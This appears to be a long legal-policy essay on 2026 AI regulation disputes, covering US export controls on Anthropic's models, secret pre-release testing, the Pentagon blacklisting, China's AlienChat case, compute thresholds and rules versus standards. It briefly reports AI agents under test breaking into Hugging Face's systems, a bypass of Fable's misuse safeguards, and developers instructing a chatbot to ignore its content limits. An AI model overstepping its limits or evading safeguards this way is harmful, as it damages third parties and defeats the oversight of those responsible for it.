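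### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organizations could use it, to defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

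According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government's reasons became public mainly through David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes his account, in which a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said that this made a cyber weapon usable, that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

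Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

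Commerce cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets Commerce require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the second concern had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the order covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, and the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

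These standards are open, but the main legal dispute was about the word "export". A Fable user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce had published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which this kind of remote access to software was not an export, and all three were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

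The best argument for Commerce is probably that access can have the same effect as an export. A foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. The export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the relevant definition, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make model access one. Alternatively, Rozenshtein suggests, some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, but the letter targeted the models and did not mention particular answers.

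An argument from similar effects is close to analogy. The Soviet Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1950 when it applied an article on railways and boats to lorry drivers. But the lorry drivers went to prison for something they had already done, while Commerce only required a licence from then on and did not punish Anthropic for releasing the models.

The order still gave Anthropic poor notice of what the law required. Anthropic could not have learned from any published rule that it needed a licence to serve customers over the internet, and the published opinions suggested that it did not. If Sacks is right, the company did know that officials wanted the flaw fixed, so the order may not have been a complete surprise. A public warning about a dangerous flaw could also help attackers find it. That would justify acting first and publishing the details after a short delay, but it does not explain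 why the letter to Anthropic left them out.

It is also doubtful that the government acted consistently. Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, had already clashed with Anthropic over a military contract, and he publicly celebrated the order. Commerce could reply that Mythos was exceptional, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But the reported bypass affected Fable and, by Anthropic's account, did not unlock any of those exceptional abilities.

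The order received little independent review while it was in force. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies in court, so challengers can mainly argue that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. On 23 June a legal technology company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the agency had exceeded its powers. Anthropic chose to negotiate. On 26 June Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

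By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce's letter, as reported by DW, said the controls ended after the company agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The company regained access by persuading the department that had issued the order, rather than by showing an independent body that the order was wrong.

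### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked for a delay so that the government could test the model's security. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI complied but objected to the process. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its complaint that such restrictions keep the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI nevertheless described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had approval to proceed,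 and the model went on general release two days later.

The White House disputed this description. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official pointed to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. Just Security adds that the order invokes no statute that could support such a system.

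If the official is right, the request was not enforcement, and OpenAI could have ignored it. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market, which gave it good reason to agree even to a request with no legal force. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Anthropic order influenced OpenAI, which also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

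The three tests give a strange result here. OpenAI had no published standard to consult before it planned the launch, and neither did the customers waiting for access. The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, making a request instead of issuing an order. It may have had good reason, since OpenAI had shown officials the model before launch and agreed to wait. But Anthropic says it also worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. And OpenAI had no official decision to appeal. An informal request can be harder to challenge than a formal order, though it is also easier to refuse.

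### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order of 2 June also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework around 1 August and decided not to publish it.

Some details have leaked. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a definition that covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same moving standard. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), companies must store a model in a high-security environment during the review, limit which employees can use it and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

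The case for keeping some of this secret is stronger than critics usually admit. The Federation of American Scientists explains that national security agencies measure models' hacking abilities with a classified test and threshold. If the government published the test, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and foreign governments could learn what American agencies consider dangerous. A fairly critical article in Tech Policy Press still accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle.

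That case does not cover everything the government has withheld. On 7 August the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued for them. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says officials had not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or the companies involved. In September the group narrowed its request to four categories, including the framework's text, the identity of the "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the system.

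The government refused the whole request on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the 30 withheld records total 60 pages, including the seven-page framework document. The government claimed exemptions for classified information, information protected by other statutes and privileged internal documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September. A list of the laws that authorize a programme would not help anyone attack a power station, so it is hard to see why national security requires the government to hide the programme's legal basis.

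Administration officials briefed a handful of companies on the framework in early August. Semafor reports industry concern that other companies may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. A small developer could release a model in good faith and learn only afterwards that officials had expected to see it first. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats similar models alike, because they do not know which models it has reviewed or what it asked of the developers.

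Critics on the left and the right have reached similar conclusions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the approach violates the rule of law, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, uses much the same phrase. The phrase seems fair as a prediction of how companies will behave, but nobody has shown that the government has punished a company for declining a review under the framework. The framework's flaw is secrecy rather than a vague word in a statute, since even a precise rule gives no notice if the government keeps it secret.

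### The Pentagon and "supply chain risk"

Among the AI cases, courts have been most involved in Anthropic's dispute with the military. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) describes what followed in early 2026. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to agree. When it did not, he announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

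The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes that define that risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. A lawyer reading the first definition would think of foreign spies, but the second could cover a much wider range of suppliers, depending on how broadly a court interprets "manipulate".

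The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in Washington that the main issue was trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and of Anthropic's growing hostility in negotiations. The concern is reasonable, because a company that supplies software can often change or restrict it after delivery, so a customer that depends on it in a war has to trust the supplier. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a customer without that trust can simply stop buying. Dunbar argued that Congress had required agencies to consider such less intrusive measures first, and that the label also damaged the company's reputation and its other business.

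Anthropic had to sue in two courts because each statute had its own route for appeal, and the courts disagreed:

- On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation under Section 3252 and the wider federal ban, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported.
- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), it accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime.
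- On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims and blocked the first designation permanently.
- On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, denied it due process and acted arbitrarily. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as saying that an "empty invocation of national security" does not entitle officials to punish their critics. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. MeriTalk notes that her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier by lawful means.

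The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned only the 2018 act. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports the majority's view that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

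Of the federal disputes, this case comes closest to a real problem of vague harm standards. Anthropic knew that Hegseth was angry and a deadline was approaching, but it could not have learned from the statutes that refusing a contract term might put it in the same legal category as a saboteur. That is a failure of notice, though a smaller one under the broader act. Lin's findings are also strong evidence of inconsistency, since officials treated the company as both a threat and a useful supplier.

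The designations received better review than the export order, because independent judges examined the government's reasons and one judge rejected them outright. But the remedy was incomplete because the second designation remained in force. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, insisted after a ruling in Anthropic's favour that the company was still designated. If an authority can reach the same result under several statutes, a defendant may have to win under each one.

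### The AlienChat prosecution

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app whose users could have romantic and sexual conversations with AI characters. According to Chinese press reports, it had over 100,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom paid. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai's Xuhui district convicted two of its developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

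The offence is in Article 363 of China's criminal code, and Article 367 defines obscene material as books, films, pictures and "other" items that describe sex explicitly. This definition was written before chatbots, but the court did not have to extend it far to cover text on a screen. The Supreme People's Court and the chief prosecutor's office had already applied it to electronic articles and text messages in 2004, and the developers could easily have found this out.

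It is less clear who produced the text. The developers had not written the conversations or built the underlying model, and each reply depended on what a user typed. The trial court relied on the developers' instructions to the model, which encouraged it to ignore its usual limits on sexual content. On this view, the developers were like a publisher who hires a ghostwriter to write pornography, and the conviction is a fairly ordinary use of an old offence. The defence argued that the instructions were meant to make the characters more lifelike, and that the chats were private exchanges that nobody else could see.

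The privacy argument has some force as a matter of harm, because obscenity laws usually aim to stop material from spreading, and a private chat with a machine does not spread the way a film does. But Article 363 punishes production for profit as well as distribution, so its wording does not require the material to reach the public. The claim that the court stretched the law would be much stronger if the developers had merely failed to filter what users asked for. Any chatbot company could then become a producer of obscene material because of its customers' behaviour.

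The thresholds in the 2004 interpretation also fit chatbots badly. They are based on the number of items, starting at 200 articles or messages, which may be a sensible way to separate small websites from large ones. A popular chatbot can generate 200 messages within minutes, so the threshold hardly distinguishes a serious offender from a minor one. The rule is precise, and the problem arises because the authorities designed it for a different technology.

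Consistency is difficult to judge from one prosecution. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of another companion app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar content that could harm minors and told it to make changes, but nobody went to prison. The lighter response might be unequal treatment, or it might reflect a real difference between the cases, since the court found that AlienChat's developers had deliberately removed limits. Both developers appealed, and Shanghai's No. 1 Intermediate People's Court began hearing the case on 14 January 2026 but adjourned that day without a decision. AlienChat is a weaker example of hidden analogy than the earlier conviction of the man who posted fake anthrax, because the wording of the offence covers much of what happened in the AlienChat case.

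### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result.

Such a claim would depend more on vague words under some laws than others. Under SB 53, a court would mostly ask whether the developer had met its planning and reporting duties, which is fairly easy to check. A claim of negligence or unfair business practices would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. There are few past cases about how a careful laboratory isolates AI agents during a test, so OpenAI could argue that it could not have known exactly what the law required.

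That argument would be stronger on the details than on the result. Nobody needs a statute to know that breaking into another company's computers is wrong, and a laboratory that tests its agents' hacking skills can foresee that they might attack the wrong target. In this respect, OpenAI can more easily know its duties than the maker of the companion chatbot can.

This case also differs from the Anthropic export order in when a court gets involved. California has to persuade a court before it can collect a penalty, whereas Commerce acted first and left others to challenge the order in court afterwards. Even if the legal standard turns out to be very open, OpenAI will be able to dispute both its meaning and the facts.

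### Europe's short record

The EU's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025, but authorities could not impose fines for breaking it until 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models a year later, so by December 2026 it had held that power for four months. Investigations of large technology companies under other EU laws have often taken years. A lack of major decisions this early would therefore not show that the authorities are restrained, or that companies understand what "significant harm" means.

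European authorities also have older laws for dealing with AI. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika from using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. This concern was very similar to the one behind the ban on manipulation. But the authority used data protection law when it fined the developer €5 million in 2025, partly for not having an adequate system to check users' ages. In January 2026 the Commission used its law on online platforms to open an investigation into sexualized images made with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

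The Replika fine suggests that a regulator may prefer to penalize a breach it can prove, even if it is mainly worried about harm. A missing age check is much easier to prove than psychological harm to a lonely user. If other authorities make the same choice, the AI Act's vaguest terms may rarely be enforced. This would reduce the risk of arbitrary fines under those terms, but companies would also wait longer for a court to explain them.

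### How far do these disputes show a pattern?

The federal cases show a pattern of governing. Within about five months, the US government restricted one company's models through a letter without detailed reasons, asked another company to delay a launch, and kept its general criteria secret. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy" made through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The companies largely confirm that description, and the White House disputes only how much choice the companies had.

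These cases do not show that open harm standards generally lead to arbitrary enforcement. Journalists and lawyers noticed them because something went wrong, and nobody has a full list of the models that companies released without interference. Two of the federal cases concern the same company, which was in open conflict with the administration. All of them come from one government in one year, and another government might use the same powers more or less carefully.

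The cases also differ in how much the wording mattered. A clearer harm standard would not have helped OpenAI, which faced a request with no legal standard behind it, or the companies that could not read the framework. In the export case, published opinions already pointed against treating remote access as an export, but Commerce acted anyway. The larger problem there, as with the Soviet Special Board, was that no independent body had to agree before the decision took effect, though the harm was much less severe because Anthropic lost 19 days of sales and none of its employees were imprisoned.

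The supply-chain dispute is better evidence that wording can matter. The designation under the narrower statute failed in court, while the one under the broader statute survived. The comparison is imperfect because different judges heard the two cases and Lin also relied on constitutional rights that did not depend on the definition. But it fits the history of criminal law, which suggests that narrow wording helps defendants most when they can get an independent judge to apply it.

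## Do detailed rules do better?

Detailed rules usually give companies better notice than open harm standards do, and officials can apply them more consistently. But they take more work to write, they prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct, and in AI they can go out of date within a couple of years. They also tend to retain some vague terms.

### What a rule costs and what it saves

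The best-known comparison is *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow (1992). A limit of 55 miles per hour and a ban on "excessive speed" might forbid the same speeds. But legislators set the limit before anyone drives, while a court decides what counts as "excessive" afterward.

A rule costs more to write because legislators have to study the problem first. A standard costs more to apply, because each driver has to guess what a court would think and each court has to think it through again. So a rule is cheaper overall if

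*n × s > d*

where *n* is the number of cases, *s* is the saving per case, and *d* is the extra cost of drafting. A "case" is any occasion when someone needs to know what the law requires, and most of these never reach a court.

Suppose a legislature wants to protect adults from companion chatbots that make them dependent. It could ban "significant harm" from dependence, or it could require these chatbots to end conversations after two hours a day. The two-hour rule costs €3 million more to research and draft. Each company spends €50,000 on lawyers and user studies to find out whether it complies with the "significant harm" standard, compared with €10,000 for the two-hour rule. The rule saves each company €40,000, so the total savings equal the extra €3 million once 75 companies are covered.

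If 30 companies a year face the question, a rule that lasts five years saves €6 million, twice its extra cost. But if a new kind of product makes the rule obsolete after two years, the rule saves only €2.4 million, and the standard would have been cheaper. This is probably the main reason the comparison is harder for AI than for road traffic.

The two-hour rule will also get some cases wrong. It cuts off a contented user who is practising Spanish, so it is over-inclusive, and it is under-inclusive because it does nothing for someone who loses sleep over 90 minutes a night. Suppose the rule gives the wrong result in 10% of cases and the standard in 6%, and that each mistake costs society €500,000. The rule's extra mistakes cost €20,000 per case on average, which halves the saving.

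Companies can make this worse by evading the rule, for example by offering the same character in two apps that each stop after two hours. If evasion raises the rule's error rate to 14%, the extra mistakes cancel the whole saving.

| Assumption | Net saving per case | Cases needed to recover €3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | €40,000 | 75 |
| Rule wrong in 10% of cases, standard in 6% | €20,000 | 150 |
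| Evasion raises the rule's error rate to 14% | €0 | No number is enough |

These numbers are invented, and the rule could easily do better with different ones. A vague standard might have the higher error rate if it led cautious companies to remove harmless features, or if officials misjudged the harm.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how complex the law is. Much of the over- and under-inclusiveness that people often blame on rules comes from the rules being simple. Legislators could exempt language lessons from the two-hour limit and add a shorter limit for late at night. The rule would then fit the harm better, but it would take more work to write and follow.

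The comparison adds up everyone's costs without considering who pays them, so it treats €1 million spent on legislative research the same as a €1 million loss to the first company that guesses wrong. Later companies can learn from the decision against the first one without bearing that loss. A legislature might therefore reasonably choose a rule that costs a little more overall, especially if the penalties are severe.

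### Compute thresholds

Compute thresholds are the clearest specification-based rules in AI law. They impose legal duties when training a model takes more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times as many.

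Rules based on training compute give developers excellent notice, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts and count them during training. But compute is not itself harmful. Legislators use it as a proxy for capability because, for years, the models trained with the most compute were also the most capable.

Researchers disagreed about this proxy from the start. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended it as a first filter because regulators can measure compute cheaply and before a model's release. They did not think compute alone should determine which safety measures a model needs. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast.

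Recent evidence favours Hooker, at least on thresholds that stand alone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), which the company published on 4 December 2026, reports that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as adding that many took "considerably less". The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants, so the number is not low because that stage was left out.

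Whether these models escape the legal duties depends on where the company sells them.

In California, detailed rules mostly do better. SB 53's main duties apply to each frontier model. A developer has to publish a report when it releases one, and a large developer's safety plan has to cover its frontier models. A Claude model below the threshold of 10^26 operations needs neither, however capable it is. Anthropic is probably still subject to the law, because "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, thinks Mythos and Fable may well have exceeded the threshold. California would then require the company to have a plan for those models but not for the others.

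In the EU, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the 10^25 threshold and has to meet the extra duties unless its provider persuades the Commission that it lacks high-impact capabilities. A model below the threshold isn't presumed to have those capabilities, but it can still be covered under the capability test or the Commission's power over equivalent models. The EU can therefore regulate efficient models that fall below its threshold, which California can't do, but companies have less certainty about whether the duties apply to them.

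California's threshold also does poorly on consistency, even if officials apply it perfectly. Two developers whose models have the same abilities and dangers can have different duties because one needed less compute for training. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If that is right, SB 53 is easier on Anthropic than on a less efficient rival with an equally dangerous model.

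McCandlish also argues that a threshold of 10^26 alone left July's Hugging Face break-in outside the regulations. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than those of most other companies, which makes the proposal more credible than the usual corporate proposal on regulation.

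Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Nesov estimates that training methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If developers cut compute that much every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over two years. By then, the new threshold would have the same gap as the old one. It would also cover more models that pose little danger, because weaker developers would still be using 10^25 operations to build mediocre ones.

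Legislators can plan for some of this. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of Parliament. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, starting in 2027, and the legislature must pass them. In Kaplow's terms, each revision adds to the drafting cost, so a simpler revision procedure makes it easier to keep the rule.

A developer could also train one huge model, keep it for internal use, and train a smaller model on its answers. California's definition counts the compute used for the smaller model's original training and any later modifications, but does not mention the compute used by the larger one. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do count operations used to generate synthetic training data, which closes part of the gap but makes the rule harder to follow. Regulators also depend on developers' own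 figures, since most laboratories treat their compute as a trade secret.

A different measure might not solve these problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that laboratories set common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Pretraining loss tracks ability more directly than compute does. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without its pretraining loss changing.

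### China's two layers

China combines a broad harm clause with a very detailed standard. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that harms the national image or undermines social stability, among other things. It also requires them to prevent discrimination, respect other people's rights, avoid endangering anyone's physical or mental health, and make their services more accurate and reliable.

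A company could not build a product from these words alone. For the details, it can turn to a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. An appendix divides the five parts of Article 4 into 31 risks, such as promoting extremism, age discrimination, disclosing trade secrets and defamation. The standard then sets out how to test for them:

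- The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political, social and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the others, and has to update the collection monthly.
- Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software checks at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all the risks in both checks.
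- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. Each sample contains at least 300 questions.
- Before collecting training data from any source, the provider checks a sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use the source.

The limit on refusals is sensible because, without it, a provider could pass the safety test with a chatbot that declined to discuss anything sensitive. The questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot simply block all political questions.

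The standard is much more useful to an engineer than Article 4. But it is less precise than it looks, because someone still has to decide whether each answer harms the national image. Suppose one reviewer objects to 70 of 1,000 answers and a stricter one objects to 130. The same model would pass with 93% under the first reviewer and fail with 87% under the second. The provider has to write its own criteria for these judgments, and an official might not share them. Four of the 31 risks are also open categories, such as "other types of discriminatory content", so the list does not specify everything the provider should test for.

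For the companion chatbot, the relevant risk is probably danger to someone's physical or mental health. The company needs at least 20 test questions on this risk. Those questions could catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but they would probably miss a user's growing dependence, because each reply may be harmless on its own. If the service is suitable for minors, the standard also requires a way for guardians to limit their use, but it has no comparable protection for lonely adults.

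A provider that passes every test in the standard has no guarantee that officials won't act against it under Article 4. The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as recommended, and by its own terms it is only a reference for the authorities. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discusses an earlier draft, likewise distinguishes the Interim Measures, which govern services directly, from the supporting documents that give practical detail.

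A model can pass the test with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, but Article 4 makes no allowance for errors. The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so unacceptable answers should be far rarer in normal use. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a service that answered a million questions a day would produce 100 violations daily. The authorities could therefore punish nearly any large provider if they wanted to.

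The standard is still useful to companies. Services able to shape public opinion must register before launch, and following the standard makes approval easier. A company with good test records can also argue that a bad answer was an accident and promise to correct it. Companies therefore get fairly good notice of how to enter the market, but much weaker notice of what might later get them into trouble.

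This much detail also creates a risk of selective enforcement. Providers are supposed to keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly, let users opt out of training in no more than four clicks, and keep records on every data source. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. If most companies break some of them, an inspector can choose whom to penalize, much as Stuntz argued about prosecutors.

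### Do people apply detailed rules more consistently?

In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida tested Hart's ban on vehicles in the park, and similar rules, on ordinary people. They gave participants cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflicted. Both affected judgments of whether someone had broken the rule, but the wording had more influence. Participants relied more on purpose when they answered spontaneously and more on wording when they had reason to think carefully.

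A larger project, *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022) by Hannikainen and colleagues, covered 15 countries and 5,794 participants across its studies. Most people again followed the letter of a rule over its spirit. The strength of this tendency varied a lot between countries, mainly because people differed in how far they let their moral opinion of an act influence their answer. Legal experts let it influence them less than others did. In one experiment, participants kept more closely to the literal wording when they were rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner without talking to each other.

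This is fairly good evidence for detailed rules. People who disagree about right and wrong can still agree on what a text says, and they seem to know it. A law against "significant harm" gives them little text to agree on, so they have to rely more on their moral opinions. But the participants judged short stories, whereas officials who enforce a technical standard have training, colleagues and earlier decisions to guide them.

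People can also disagree about what a familiar word covers. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Kevin Tobia asked laypeople, law students and judges whether various objects were vehicles. Those who worked from a dictionary definition counted many more things as vehicles than those who worked from examples of how people use the word. A legislature that bans "vehicles" may therefore not realize how much the ban's scope depends on the method used to interpret the word.

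Experienced judges can also disagree about detailed rules. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Some judges received a fixed rule for choosing the law and others a flexible standard. The experiment also varied the legally relevant facts and how sympathetic the parties were. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* reports at best weak evidence that the rule constrained the judges more than the standard did. Only a few judges saw each combination of conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

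Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated this experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). The model reached the legally correct result every time, while by their count the judges had done so in 52% of cases. But a judge may depart from the law because the result seems unjust, so even if machines made enforcement consistent, they would not obviously make it better. The 1947 Soviet theft decree, for example, would have been even harsher if a machine had applied it to the letter.

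Other studies found much less stability. In early 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave three leading models 500 hard legal questions from real cases and asked each question repeatedly. The steadiest model changed its answer about who should win on about a tenth of the questions, and the least steady did so on about half. Those models are now old. *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), by Purushothama and colleagues, found that rewording a question about the meaning of a legal text could reverse a model's answer, and that the answers matched human judgments only weakly to moderately.

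Better drafting seems to help. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by He and colleagues, tested the kind of written principles that companies use to govern their models' behaviour by having a panel of simulated interpreters apply them to 5,000 scenarios based on real chatbot conversations. The interpreters agreed more when the researchers rewrote ambiguous principles, and also when they kept the wording but told the interpreters how to read it. A regulator could try something similar before publishing a law. But high agreement among language models might partly reflect similar training, so it would be wise to test the draft on people too.

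Cheap and reliable models could change Kaplow's comparison. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that machines would eventually turn broad legal goals into specific instructions for each situation, called "microdirectives". The chatbot company could describe a new feature and learn at once whether it was lawful. That would combine the flexibility of a standard with the notice of a rule, but only if the regulator had to honour the answer; otherwise the company would just be getting legal advice faster.

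### Which should come first when the technology is changing?

The best argument for starting with standards is that nobody yet knows what the right rules are. Schuett and colleagues make this argument in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which recommends that regulators first hold developers of the most advanced AI to high-level safety principles and supervise them closely. Their argument depends on three assumptions: the risks are changing and poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are in the best position to improve them. A detailed rule written too early could lock in a poor practice and encourage companies to comply on paper without improving safety.

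China's standard gives this argument some support. It was up to date in 2025 for chatbots that answer questions, but its tests mostly cover the content of individual answers. They do little to measure whether a group of agents will break into another company's computers. A duty to take reasonable precautions would cover that danger without a new standard, and a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had answered 2,000 questions well.

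The best argument for rules is their effect on the people who enforce them. Antonin Scalia, who wrote the *Johnson* opinion on vagueness, argued in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989) that judges who announce a clear rule restrain themselves as well as everyone else, because they have to follow it in the next case even if they dislike the result or prefer the other party. A clear rule also gives them a justification to cite when the right decision is unpopular. These points apply at least as strongly to a regulator or a minister, who usually has less independence than a judge.

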